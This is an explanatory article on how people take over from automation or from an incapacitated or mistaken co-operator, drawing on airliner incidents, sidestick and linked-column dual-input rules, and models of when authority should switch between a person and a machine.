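# Human override under degraded conditions: shared controls, backup operators and AI agents

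## What an override is and which failures call for one

In an override, a person replaces or stops the commands of an automated system or another operator. Most of the worked examples come from aviation, because an airliner has two pilots, each with a set of controls, and investigators write up what happens when one of the pilots fails.

On 11 August 2018 a Swiss Airbus A320 was flying from Zurich to Nice with 166 passengers when the captain told the co-pilot they had to land at once. Before the co-pilot had grasped the urgency, the captain fainted onto the controls and the aircraft banked to the right. The co-pilot levelled it. The captain slumped forward again, the aircraft banked left, and the co-pilot levelled it a second time and began the landing. According to The Daily Beast's *Flight Captain Passed Out on Passenger Jet in Horror Landing*, which draws on the Swiss investigators' report,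 the captain regained consciousness 200 feet above the ground. A blood test later pointed to serious food poisoning. Nobody on board was injured.

The co-pilot's action was an override, and the takeover was the part in which the co-pilot gained authority and began to control the aircraft. Authority belongs to whoever's commands the system obeys at a given moment. It was briefly unclear here because the captain's weight on the controls moved the aircraft just as a deliberate command would have. Handback is the return of authority to the first operator or to the automation. At 200 feet and a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, an aircraft is about 17 seconds from the runway, so handback to a pilot who has just regained consciousness would be a poor choice.

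*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA review by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes mismatches between authority and responsibility, in which one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the one acting, which is an additional task.

Under shared control, two controllers, human or automatic, act on the same task at the same time. They can also trade control, with one handing the task over completely. Under supervisory control, automation does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals, watches and steps in. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Degraded mode is operation after a failure has removed some function, information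 or person that normal operation relies on. The Swiss flight was in degraded mode from the moment the captain fainted, although nothing on the aircraft had broken.

### Three arrangements that look alike

A person can override a machine, a second person can override the first, and a machine can take over from a person. An industry committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguished these three cases in the FAA's *Recommendation 15-10* (2015), which concerns interventions in an aircraft's flight path.

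In the committee's example of a person overriding a machine, a pilot changes the route in the flight computer and expects a level turn to the right. The aircraft instead rolls left, adds power and pitches up, so the pilot disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies by hand. The difficulty is understanding what the autopilot is doing and knowing which switch stops it, since there is no colleague to offend or argue with about who is in charge. Sometimes it is better not to override. If the aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path just as the windshear warning sounds and the guidance switches to its escape programme, intervening may make matters worse.

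A pilot who overrides a colleague has to deal with the other person as well as the controls. Airlines divide the crew into a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft, and a pilot monitoring, who checks and stands ready to take over. The pilot monitoring first calls out the deviation ("1 dot high") and expects a correction. If the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges in a row, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around" and flies the aircraft away from the runway. The committee wanted airlines to specify in advance what the pilot who was flying must then do, so that the two never dispute who has control.

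The recommendation mentions machines taking over from people only in a note. Airbus aircraft such as the A320 have "hard protections", limits that the flight computers enforce even against the pilot's commands. The committee treated these as another automation behaviour that pilots must understand well enough to judge whether to step in. Under the definition used here, a hard protection is not an override because no person performs it, but it can create the need for one. Hard protections guard against pilot mistakes, but they also restrict a pilot who is right when the computer is wrong.

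### Who decides and who acts

Scales of automation try to put the division of labour into numbers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Their ten-level scale, in the form in which later writers usually give it, runs from a person who decides and does everything to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle of the scale matters most for overrides:

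| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Withhold approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Veto before the deadline |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Stop or undo the action |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

At level 5, the system does nothing unless the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects in time, so an override has a deadline. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) includes a current example, a prototype assistant for remotely run airport towers. The AI carries out some routine tasks itself, and the human controller, who keeps overall charge, can veto any of them. From level 7 upwards, the person can only react to what the system has already done. This matters a good deal for AI agents, which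 are AI models that use connected tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

A single number cannot describe a system that is highly automated in one respect and manual in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own degree of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Unlike the older scale, this split shows that a person with full control over the decision may still decide badly because the automated functions before it supplied false information.

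Kaliardos (2022), who works at the FAA, doubts in *Enough Fluff* that any such scale helps a designer much. He breaks driving down into a few basic functions and arrives at 24 functional states, which the car industry's standard compresses into six levels. He also finds that "supervisory control", as used in one FAA concept for urban air taxis, could cover nearly any degree of control and monitoring, including the way pilots fly airliners now. His objection is fair for design and certification, where the detail of each function matters. For overrides, it is still worth asking the coarser question of whether a person can intervene at all. On the European regulator's scale for aviation AI, this is the difference between level 3A, where the AI runs the operation and a person can intervene, and level 3B, where the person cannot.

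### The steps of an override

In every override, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the problem, decide to act, gain authority, stabilise the system and, if the operation continues, hand control back.

Someone has to notice a failure before anyone can override, and noticing is less dependable than it looks. Thomas and Dismukes, an airline training captain and a NASA psychologist, call monitoring and cross-checking potentially the last line of defence. Neogi and colleagues report a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State in which five electric delivery drones flew 60 flights in a day, one of them with a degrading battery. If nobody caught the fault, that drone would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. None of the monitoring schemes the group tried detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when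 they checked. Busy agents also put off their checks until the critical moment had passed, and a skipped check usually has no visible consequence.

A pilot who sees a deviation must then diagnose it to know which intervention suits it. Deciding to act is arguably the hardest step to teach. The FAA's committee thought that communication and hand-flying can be trained, but that judgement is harder to train. The two-challenge rule helps by replacing part of that judgement with a count of challenges.

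How an operator gains authority depends on the hardware, including whether the two pilots' controls move together or separately. Stabilising is a separate step because the new controller seldom starts from a matching position. When an operator takes a remote manipulator back from a computer, the hand control may be in one position and the distant arm in another, and something has to remove that mismatch before manual control can safely begin. Before control is handed back, someone has to judge that the original cause of the override has gone.

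A Lufthansa flight shows how one blocked step prevents the others. The captain of an A321 had left the flight deck, and the first officer fell ill and lost consciousness. According to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision*, the captain tried three times to get back through the locked door and failed. A cabin crew member called the flight deck on the intercom and got no answer. The captain then entered the emergency code, which opens the door only after a timer runs out. Before it ran out, the first officer, pale and sweating, opened the door from inside, and the captain took control immediately. By then, the aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with nobody at the controls, according to CBS 58's *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted*.

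The captain had noticed the problem, had decided to act and could certainly fly the aircraft, but none of that helped while the captain was locked out of the cockpit. A failure at another step would have done similar damage. If the captain had assumed the first officer was silent because of being busy, the captain would not have entered the emergency code. If the captain had got in and misread what the automation was doing, the takeover itself might have upset the aircraft. The first officer did regain consciousness, but handing back the controls would have restored the original hazard. The captain diverted to Madrid and landed about 20 minutes later.

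### The failures that call for an override

The operator in control may be absent, mistaken or hostile. Absence includes incapacitation, and an incapacitated pilot is not always passive, as the Swiss flight showed. On 24 June 2026 the captain of a PAL Airlines turboprop flying from Newark to Halifax had an apparent seizure. IBTimes UK's *'It Was Horrifying'* quotes a passenger who felt the aircraft swerve before a flight attendant pulled the captain into the aisle. Five passengers held him down there for about 40 minutes. The first officer landed the aircraft alone at Boston.

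The same article gives figures that the pilots' union ALPA takes from an FAA circular. Between 1980 and 1989, all 32 incapacitations in single-pilot commercial operations resulted in fatalities, while all 51 in two-pilot airline operations ended in safe recoveries. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of a second pilot a little, because the aircraft differ and a lone pilot who faints and recovers may never report it.

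A mistaken operator is conscious and in control but wrong. The two challenges suit this case because a mistaken colleague can usually still listen. A hostile operator will work against the takeover. Protection against hostility can also obstruct takeovers in the other cases, since a cockpit door strong enough to stop an attacker will also keep out a captain whose colleague has collapsed inside.

Automation can fail by quitting or by continuing to act on false data. When an autopilot disconnects, the person receives the whole task at once, often at a bad moment, but knows that the machine has stopped. False data gives no such signal. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, tested pilots' responses to eight autopilot malfunctions, some obvious and some subtle. A runaway trim motor pushes the nose up or down, which the pilot soon feels. When a pitch sensor drifts, the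 autopilot steers gently away from the intended path while appearing to work normally.

Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examines 14 accidents in which crews prevented the worst outcome. The pilots adapted procedures and sometimes worked out solutions by trial and error. Both sets include only successful rescues, so neither can show how often rescues fail.

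Two more failures can stop the override itself from working. The first is a lost communication link. A remote operator may notice the problem, diagnose it and decide correctly, but the command doesn't reach the vehicle, which does whatever its designers chose for that case, such as circling or flying home. The second is a failure of the override control, or of a system it depends on. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an electric aircraft with eight rotors, whose flight computer adjusts each rotor continuously. If that computer fails catastrophically, it is unclear what, if anything, a pilot could do.

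### Redundancy and common causes

The usual answer to failure is a second backup, and the arithmetic is attractive as long as the backups are independent. Suppose that each of two backups fails once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion on which somebody needs it. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail together with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands.

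Now suppose that 5% of failures come from an event that disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The 5% is an assumption for the sake of the sum, not a measured rate. The joint probability becomes

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about once in 20,000. The pair is some 50 times less reliable than the first sum promised, and nearly all of the risk sits in the first term.

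Shared causes limit the benefit of more reliable components. If the backups failed independently, making each one ten times more reliable would cut the joint failure rate a hundredfold. With 5% of failures still shared, it cuts the rate only about tenfold, to once in 200,000. A third backup of the same kind adds almost nothing if the shared event disables it too. With these numbers, shared causes produce as many joint failures as coincidence does once as few as one failure in 1,000 is shared.

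The Swiss captain's food poisoning is an everyday example. If both pilots had eaten the same bad meal, the second pilot might have been unable to take over, which is why many airlines have the two eat different dishes. The same problem arises when a false airspeed reading feeds both the autopilot and the pilot's display, because the pilot who should catch the autopilot's error sees the same false reading.

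Aircraft certification already relies on people in this way. US rules require designers to limit how often equipment enters states that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and to alert the crew so that they can correct the failure. The safety analysis includes the crew's expected response, but Neogi and colleagues point out that crews do not always react as designers anticipate. A pilot can serve as the backup in such an analysis only with enough time, awareness and skill to respond. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two committees of the standards body SAE to address the human side of these assessments. As of 2025, the industry still had no well-established, agreed document on how to validate assumptions about how crews will respond.

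## Transferring authority between two sets of controls

A second pilot can act as a backup only if the aircraft responds to that pilot's controls at the moment of takeover. Designers therefore have to decide what happens when both pilots use their controls at once, which is known as dual input. Airbus, Boeing and the turboprop manufacturer ATR chose rules that give the second pilot different amounts of authority.

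### Airbus sidesticks

Each Airbus pilot flies by hand with a sidestick, a small stick beside the seat that springs back to the centre. The two sticks are not connected, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. According to *Flightstick and Tiller*, a guide from the FlyByWire project, which recreates the A320 for home flight simulators, the aircraft's computers add the two pilots' commands together. Opposite movements therefore offset each other, and the computers cap the total at the maximum one stick could command alone. The total then passes through the control law, the rules the computers use to turn pilot commands into movements of the control surfaces.

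During a dual input, two green lights come on in front of the pilots and a recorded voice announces "DUAL INPUT". Denti (2015), a contributor to the pilots' forum PPRuNe, says the trigger is 2° of movement on both sticks.

Each stick also has a priority button. While a pilot holds it down, the other stick has no effect. According to A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority*, a page by a hobbyist simulator builder, a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost authority, and a voice message announces which side has priority. If both pilots press their buttons, the last one to press gets priority. A pilot can therefore always recover authority from a colleague who took it by mistake, but the colleague can take it back just as easily, so the crew must still agree on who should be flying.

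The button also helps when a stick jams or a pilot collapses onto it. According to an accident report quoted in the PPRuNe thread *Air Asia Indonesia Lost Contact from Surabaya to Singapore*, the aircraft keeps adding the affected stick's command to the other pilot's. Pressing the button removes the unwanted command at once. Holding it for 40 seconds latches the priority, so the pilot can let go and the affected stick stays disabled until somebody presses either button again. The 40-second figure comes from second-hand accounts of Airbus's documents, so the manual for the specific aircraft is a better source for the exact delay.

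### Linked columns and breakout mechanisms

The Boeing 777's two control columns are linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other pilot's column moves too. This lets the second pilot see what the first is doing, but if ice or a loose object jammed one column, the link would hold the other still as well. Designers therefore add a breakout mechanism, which uncouples two linked controls when opposing forces exceed a threshold.

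*Dual inputs*, a safety digest from the French accident investigation authority BEA, reports that the 777's two control columns separate when the opposing forces on them differ by more than 23 kg (about 50 lb). The flight computers then use the average of the two columns' positions. The columns reconnect automatically when the opposing forces fall below the threshold. The control wheels, which roll the aircraft left and right, work the same way.

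On the ATR 72, by contrast, the controls separate when the pilots apply opposing forces of 50 to 55 decanewtons (roughly 110 to 125 lb) to each, and they stay separated for the rest of the flight. Each pilot's control then moves only the elevator on its own side of the tail. The elevators are the hinged surfaces that pitch the nose up or down.

Both mechanisms are designed for a jam. Two pilots pushing and pulling against each other produce the same kind of force as a stuck column, so the mechanisms respond the same way in either case.

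### The same disagreement in each aircraft

Suppose the left pilot commands 4 units nose-down while the right pilot commands 10 units nose-up, on a scale where each control can travel 16 units either way. The units measure the commands that reach the flight computers or the elevators. The resulting nose movement depends on speed, control law and other factors.

| Arrangement | Left −4, right +10 | Left jammed at 0, right +10 |
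|---|---|---|
| Airbus, nobody presses a button | +6 | +10 |
| Airbus, left pilot has priority | −4 | 0 |
| Airbus, right pilot has priority | +10 | +10 |
| Boeing 777, columns parted | +3 | +5 |
| ATR 72, controls parted | Left elevator −4, right elevator +10 | Left elevator 0, right elevator +10 |

If the left pilot commands −4 (nose down) and the right pilot commands +10 (nose up), the Airbus adds the inputs to get +6, and the 777 averages them to get +3. If the left pilot is correct, the nose still goes up under both rules, though less than the right pilot asked for. The left pilot can get −4 only by pressing the priority button, which the 777 doesn't have.

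The rules also give different results when the pilots agree. If both pull by 10, averaging the two positions leaves the command at +10, while the Airbus rule adds them to get +20, which the computers cap at +16. A captain who tries to help by adding a small input to a co-pilot's correct one may therefore produce a much bigger response than either of them intended.

The mean has a cost when one column is jammed at neutral. The free pilot's command becomes

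(0 + 10) / 2 = +5,

or half of what the pilot asked for. Even at the full travel of 16, the computers receive only +8. If the column jams at −4 instead, the most the free pilot can get is (−4 + 16) / 2 = +6. The breakout mechanism has freed the pilot's column, then, but the jammed one still takes half the vote. A pilot who doesn't know this will find the aircraft oddly sluggish and may suspect another failure. On an Airbus, a stick stuck at neutral contributes zero, and the priority button removes a stick stuck anywhere else.

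In the first case, the ATR's two elevators move in opposite directions. If both are equally effective, the nose responds roughly as it would if both were at their average position, but the two halves of the tail also strain against each other. BEA warns that continued dual input can make the flight path imprecise or even unstable, and that structural loads can become critical at high speed.

### Whether linked controls prevent conflict

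Dual input can occur even when the control columns are linked, though pilots have long argued that it is a problem of independent sidesticks because linked columns let each pilot see and feel the other's movements. BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* describes a strong counterexample, flight AF011, which was approaching Paris from New York on 5 April 2022. FlightGlobal reports that the crew switched off the autopilot at 1,670 feet, in cloud and with no view of the ground.

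The co-pilot, who was flying, was surprised by the bank angle and broke off the approach. BEA's event page gives the bank as 6°, while its *Other reports* gives about 0.5° to the right, based on the recorded flight data. Neither angle is dangerous, and the investigators found no fault in the flight controls. After breaking off the approach, the co-pilot pulled the nose up so quickly that the captain, who was monitoring, pushed the other way.

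Both pilots stayed on the controls for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, they opposed each other hard enough to disconnect the two columns in pitch, and the roll controls also disconnected briefly twice. According to FlightGlobal's account of the final report, neither pilot knew that the controls could disconnect. They eventually recovered the flight path and landed from another approach. The linked columns had let each pilot feel that someone else was on the controls, but this hadn't been enough to end the conflict.

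Two ATR cases were similar. In one, on 4 April 2022, the day before the Paris incident, an Air Tahiti ATR 72 met windshear while landing on the island of Hiva Oa. The captain expected a hard touchdown and used his controls while the co-pilot was still flying. Both pilots made inputs for about ten seconds, even after the crew had begun to climb away and the captain had called out that he was taking control. The two sets of controls had disconnected from each other and could not be reconnected in flight, so the crew had to discuss the situation and land with them disconnected.

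The other ATR was descending towards Sydney for Virgin Australia Regional Airlines on 20 February 2014 when windshear increased its speed. The co-pilot reduced power and raised the nose to slow down. The captain, worried about the speed limit, took hold of the controls without saying so. The co-pilot didn't know the captain was also holding the controls and pushed in the opposite direction, which disconnected the two sets of controls from each other. The manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's load limit, badly damaged the tail and injured a cabin crew member who wasn't wearing a seatbelt.

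A link between the controls transmits movement and force, but it cannot show who is responsible for them. In turbulence, a pilot who feels the column resist may well attribute the resistance to the weather or a fault. The Sydney co-pilot's reaction fits this explanation, but it would also fit a pilot who had no time to think about the cause.

After the Paris incident, Air France began monitoring dual inputs on its 777s and 787s. It also searched five years of earlier flight data for similar events and found no other case in which the two sets of controls had separated. Dual inputs without separation were more common, at 0.4 per 1,000 flights on the 777 fleet in 2022. The rate on the airline's Airbus fleet was 0.44.

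The airline collected these two nearly identical rates differently. The 777 figure comes from a systematic search of recorded data for times in manual flight when both pilots applied force to the pitch controls for more than one second. The Airbus figure counts reported occurrences, and BEA notes that the "DUAL INPUT" warning encourages Airbus crews to report. The 777 has no such warning, so a count of pilots' reports would have missed many events. If some Airbus crews didn't report a dual input despite the warning, the true Airbus rate is higher than 0.44. The comparison is therefore good evidence that dual input happens on linked controls, but weak evidence that it happens equally often on both types of aircraft.

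The rates also don't measure danger. In a 2006 analysis, Airbus divided dual inputs into accidental movements that hardly matter, brief "comfort" corrections by the monitoring pilot, and instinctive reactions to something unexpected, which were larger and lasted longer. The 777 events in the Air France data were mostly short actions by the monitoring pilot during take-off rotation or just before touchdown. The captains in Paris, Hiva Oa and Sydney all reacted instinctively to what they saw as immediate danger. An airline can't use a count dominated by small corrections to judge which design copes better with a frightened captain.

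Linked controls probably help a monitoring pilot see a problem develop, as the training accidents on Airbus aircraft suggest. But they don't prevent two pilots from making opposing inputs, and the ATR's logic can make those inputs more damaging.

### Grabbing the stick or pressing the button

On 5 July 2007, a trainee co-pilot was landing an A320 on the Greek island of Kos. According to *Airbus A320, G-DHJZ* (2008), a bulletin from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), the aircraft was descending at about 900 feet a minute, or 15 feet a second, which left a little over three seconds between the automatic "fifty" callout and the runway. The co-pilot began the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent before touchdown, at about 35 feet, which was too late. The captain pulled back on the other stick at almost the same moment, and the aircraft hit the runway hard enough to wreck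 the main landing gear.

The captain, who had years of experience on Boeings, told the investigators that monitoring a trainee in an Airbus was "certainly not as intuitive" because he couldn't sense the trainee's inputs. In a Boeing, he could have seen and felt that the column wasn't moving back before the aircraft showed any effect. The investigators tested this in a simulator, where one of them played the trainee and stopped moving the stick at 50 feet. The experienced examiner in the other seat, who had not been warned of the deliberate errors, could not step in before the aircraft hit the runway. SKYbrary's *A321, Manchester UK, 2008 (1)* describes another hard landing in training, the following year, which investigators partly blamed on the trainer being unable to observe the trainee's stick inputs.

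The Kos bulletin also describes taking over by moving the stick as "highly instinctive" and pressing the priority button as "a highly cognitive action". A frightened pilot will reach for the stick without deciding to. To use the button, the same frightened pilot must remember that the other stick is still active and that pressing the button will disable it.

Pressing it would not have saved the Kos landing, because both pilots were pulling in the same direction and the sum of their commands was already at or near the cap. The captain lacked time because he had no early sign of the co-pilot's mistake.

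The button would have made a difference at Luton in February 2012, when an A319 was about to land too hard with a captain in training at the controls. Both pilots began a go-around, but the trainee pushed the sidestick forward while the commander pulled his back. The commander was right to pull, but his input only cancelled part of the trainee's push. *A319, Luton UK, 2012* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the net effect was a nose-down command, and that the commander's nose-up input would have had its full effect if he had pressed the button.

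The worst case is AirAsia flight 8501, an A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore on 28 December 2014 with 162 people on board. A recurring fault in its rudder system led to two flight computers losing power. The autopilot disconnected, the flight controls reverted to a control law with fewer protections, and the aircraft rolled 54° to the left. Nine seconds passed before the co-pilot moved a sidestick. The co-pilot then pulled back, mostly to the limit, for the rest of the flight. The aircraft climbed steeply and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

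The captain made two brief inputs and then, 11 seconds after the stall warning began, a continuous one that lasted until the recording ended about three minutes later. According to AirlineGeeks' *Final Report of Air Asia Crash Leaves Questions on Pilot Ability*, the captain was pushing forward, the correct response to a stall, while the co-pilot pulled. The two commands largely cancelled each other out. The pilots of Air France 447 also made conflicting inputs during a stall before it crashed in 2009.

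The captain pressed the priority button twice, for two seconds and five seconds. Priority begins the moment the pilot presses the button, so he would have had sole authority for about seven seconds in total. AirlineGeeks writes that the mechanism needs at least 40 seconds, but that is the time needed to latch priority so that it continues after release. Each time the captain let go, the co-pilot's full pull was again added to his own input. A pilot who expects one press to be enough may not realise that priority has ended, because a short press works only while the button is held and gives no lasting sign that it has stopped working. Nobody can know whether the captain made this mistake or let go for another reason.

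The spoken call in a takeover is meant to make the other pilot release the controls. AeroInside's *Easyjet A319 at London on Feb 14th 2012, severe hard touch down* quotes the rule in the Luton operator's manual, which combines instinctive and deliberate action in one drill. The monitoring pilot must call "I have control", press the takeover button and keep it pressed until the transfer is clearly established. In critical phases of flight, the monitoring pilot should also be ready to act, for instance by resting a hand on the console or the stick, near the button.

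On linked controls without a dual-input warning, the spoken call is the only safeguard against a conflict, and BEA considers it fragile when the crew is under stress. The Air Tahiti captain made the call, but the dual input continued. At Kos, the captain took over after the first bounce without speaking, and the co-pilot had no doubt about what was happening and released the stick. A call helps when the other pilot can hear and process it, but the conflict ends only when one pilot releases the controls. A pilot absorbed in an emergency may not take in the call or let go.

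The full drill does work. In June 2025 a Jetstar A321 floated too long above the runway in Sydney and drifted left, so the captain ordered a go-around. As the nose rose and the aircraft sped up, the captain instinctively moved the sidestick while the first officer was still flying. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026) reports that the alert sounded, and that the captain then pressed the button and announced "I have control". The first officer switched to monitoring. The change of roles interrupted the go-around procedure, and the crew retracted the first stage of flap after the landing gear instead of before it. The mistake did no harm, but a takeover always uses up some of the crew's attention when they have little to spare.

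AAIB's *Airbus A320-214, G-EZGY* (2025) shows why the manual tells pilots to keep the button pressed. The commander had taken control when the co-pilot pushed the other stick forward, which the co-pilot later could not remember doing. The push had no effect because the commander was still holding the button.

Grabbing the controls is a better trigger for an override than pressing a button, because pilots do it quickly and without training. But the other pilot's commands are still added to their own until someone thinks to press the button, which removes them. The Luton and AirAsia cases suggest that when a design needs both actions, pilots will sometimes only grab the controls.

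### Electronically coupled sticks

Electric motors can make two separate sidesticks move together, which would give Airbus pilots the feel of linked columns. Airbus ran trials of this decades ago, described in an undated article that A33Zab (2013) reposted in *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?*. The article reads like an Airbus publication from around 2000. Airbus had an interest in defending its existing sticks, but the article reports advantages as well as drawbacks.

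In the trials, motors moved one stick to match the position of the other. This helped trainers follow a trainee's inputs in normal conditions. The benefit was smaller in emergencies, because a sidestick moves only a short distance and a stressed pilot moves it quickly. The monitoring pilot struggled to tell what the other pilot was doing, and the monitoring pilot's small corrections usually went unnoticed. A runaway motor could also drive a stick into a pilot's hand, and the coupling exposed both sticks to a common-cause failure.

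Airbus then tested cheaper cues for dual input: flashing lights, the voice message and a motor that made both sticks vibrate. Guest pilots from airlines, unions and regulators flew A330 and A340 aircraft while an Airbus pilot secretly made dual inputs during tight turns, landings, stall warnings and other demanding manoeuvres. The guests agreed that the lights were easy to miss in daylight, and that vibration was probably the only useful cue under high stress. They also thought that none of the cues should be compulsory, since only crew discipline can prevent dual input. But crew discipline weakens under high stress, so a cue that pilots still notice then seems worth having.

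*Evaluation of Novel Concepts for Takeover Control using Electronically Coupled Sidesticks* (Sampaio, Jones and Walko, 2018) describes simulator trials of two ways to uncouple a helicopter's sidesticks during a takeover. In low-level flight, a takeover can itself lead to a loss of control if the pilot taking over has to overpower a colleague and then overcorrects. In the trials, either the pilot pressed a priority button or the sticks uncoupled automatically once the force on them passed a threshold. With both methods, pilots completed the takeovers without overcontrolling and with less workload than when the sticks stayed coupled.

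The automatic version is attractive because the instinctive action triggers the takeover, so the pilot has nothing else to remember. It partly resembles the 777's breakout mechanism, but it gives priority to one pilot instead of averaging both pilots' inputs. Its weakness is that force is a poor indicator of who is right. A panicked pilot, or an unconscious one slumped on a stick, can exert a lot of force, so pilots would still need a deliberate way to reverse the takeover.

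### Haptic shared control

The same motors can let a person and an automated system steer through one control. In haptic shared control, which David Abbink and colleagues did much to develop, the automation applies a force to the stick or steering wheel. The person feels this force and can follow or resist it. The resulting position of the stick or wheel is the command.

The usual way to describe such a mixture is a weighted average:

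u = (1 − α)u_H + αu_A

Here u_H is the person's command, u_A is the automation's command and α is the automation's share of authority. At α = 0 the person has complete control, and at α = 1 the automation does. In a purely electronic system, a designer has to choose α or write a rule that changes it.

In the haptic version, the person's muscles help to set α. As a simplification, treat the person and the automation as two springs that each pull the control towards a target position, with stiffness k_H and k_A. The control comes to rest where the two forces balance:

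u = (k_H u_H + k_A u_A) / (k_H + k_A)

This is the same weighted average, with α = k_A / (k_H + k_A). In the earlier disagreement, the person was at −4 and the automation at +10. If both are equally stiff, the result is +3, the same as the mean on a 777. If the person grips three times as stiffly as the automation, the result is (3 × −4 + 10) / 4 = −0.5. At nine times the stiffness, it is −2.6.

A person can therefore gain authority by gripping harder, which a frightened person tends to do anyway, and can feel the disagreement while it lasts. A relaxed grip gives the automation most of the authority. But the person never quite reaches −4 while the automation keeps pushing, and has to keep up the effort until the disagreement ends. If a bad sensor has given the automation a false target, it will push steadily in the wrong direction. A haptic system that has to allow for override still needs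 a way to switch the force off.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) object more broadly to blending in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, which cites a 2018 review by Abbink and colleagues among the work on blending. They argue that blending requires a person to provide commands at every moment, which is tiring and prevents them from supervising several machines at once. It also depends on correctly guessing what the person intends and on weights that designers tune by hand. They prefer to give one controller full authority at a time and calculate when to switch.

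### A model of when authority should switch

In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, either the person or the automation is in control at each step. When the person is in control, the automation gains authority only if both agree. When the automation is in control, the person can take over by agreement or try to override it without agreement. Such an override succeeds only with probability p, the person's "override propensity".

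Taking over has costs, such as the effort of switching attention. Call the person's cost h and the automation's cost a. Let D be the extra future cost of leaving the automation in charge instead of the person. Measured against a future in which the person is already in control, the three choices cost:

- leaving the automation in charge: D
- overriding alone: h + (1 − p)D
- handing over by agreement: h + a

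Overriding alone beats doing nothing when D is at least h / p. It beats an agreed handover when D is at most a / (1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

p ≥ h / (h + a).

In the authors' example, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Suppose D is 0.5. For a person with p = 0.7, overriding has an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 for either alternative. With p = 0.4, the expected loss rises to 0.6 and overriding is the worst choice. When p is below the threshold, the authors advise designers to alert the person or make takeovers easier. If a better interface cut h to 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 0.33.

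The paper tests the model on a simulated drone that has to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. The value of p is 0.3 at the start of the descent, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 at the end. The switching policy had a total cost of 40.5, which is 6% lower than when the simulated person always flew (43.2) and 11% lower than when the automation always did (45.6). The paper's conclusion claims reductions of 35% and 47%, which its results don't support.

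A simpler rule gave control to the simulated person whenever the drone was too far from its target and took it back once the drone was close. It did worse than either controller alone, with a cost of 55.3, which the authors attribute to unnecessary switches. This is some evidence against triggering takeovers by the size of the error alone, although they tried only one threshold on one easy task.

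The study used a mathematical controller in place of a real person. This controller corrects errors quickly, never misreads the situation, shares the automation's goal exactly and is given the costs. The AirAsia co-pilot, who pulled back throughout a stall, would not fit any of these assumptions. The model also assumes that only one controller can act at a time, so it cannot represent dual input.

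The meaning of p also varies between papers. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses the same equations but defines p as the chance that an override attempt succeeds, given interface delays and the way the system arbitrates between commands. A low p would then not distinguish a person who is reluctant to take over from one who is blocked. Another alert would not have helped the Lufthansa captain, who was already determined to take over but was locked out of the cockpit.

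In practice, a designer would have to estimate p by watching people. The authors suggest dividing the number of times a person overrode the automation by the number of times the automation was in control and hadn't requested help. This counts every uneventful moment as a missed override. An attentive supervisor of a reliable machine would rarely have reason to step in, so the estimate would classify that person as someone who can't be relied on to do so.

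## Cutting off automation that acts on false data

Switching off an airliner's autopilot, which follows a chosen route, height or speed, leaves other automatic functions running. These adjust the aircraft's balance and keep it within safe limits, even while a pilot flies by hand. With the autopilot off, automatic commands pushed the nose down on Qantas flight 72 in 2008, on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao in 2014, and in two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The 737 MAX function works only when the autopilot is off, and the nose-down command on the Lufthansa flight began when the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot.

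All of these commands started with a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Small vanes on the fuselage measure it. A high angle can lead to a stall, so lowering the nose is the right response if the reading is correct.

### The Airbus control laws

Airbus aircraft lose their automatic functions in planned steps. The ATSB, Australia's accident investigator, describes the A330's three control laws in its final report on Qantas 72.

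| Control law | What the computers still protect | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Limits on angle of attack, structural load, pitch, bank and speed | Steer, while the computers trim |
| Alternate | Some limits, by different rules, but not the one on angle of attack | Avoid a stall unaided, and trim by hand after some failures |
| Direct | Nothing | Stay within every limit, and trim by hand |

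Trimming means setting the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, so the pilot doesn't have to keep holding the stick back or forward. The elevators handle short-term changes. In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, and the pilot trims with a wheel beside the seat.

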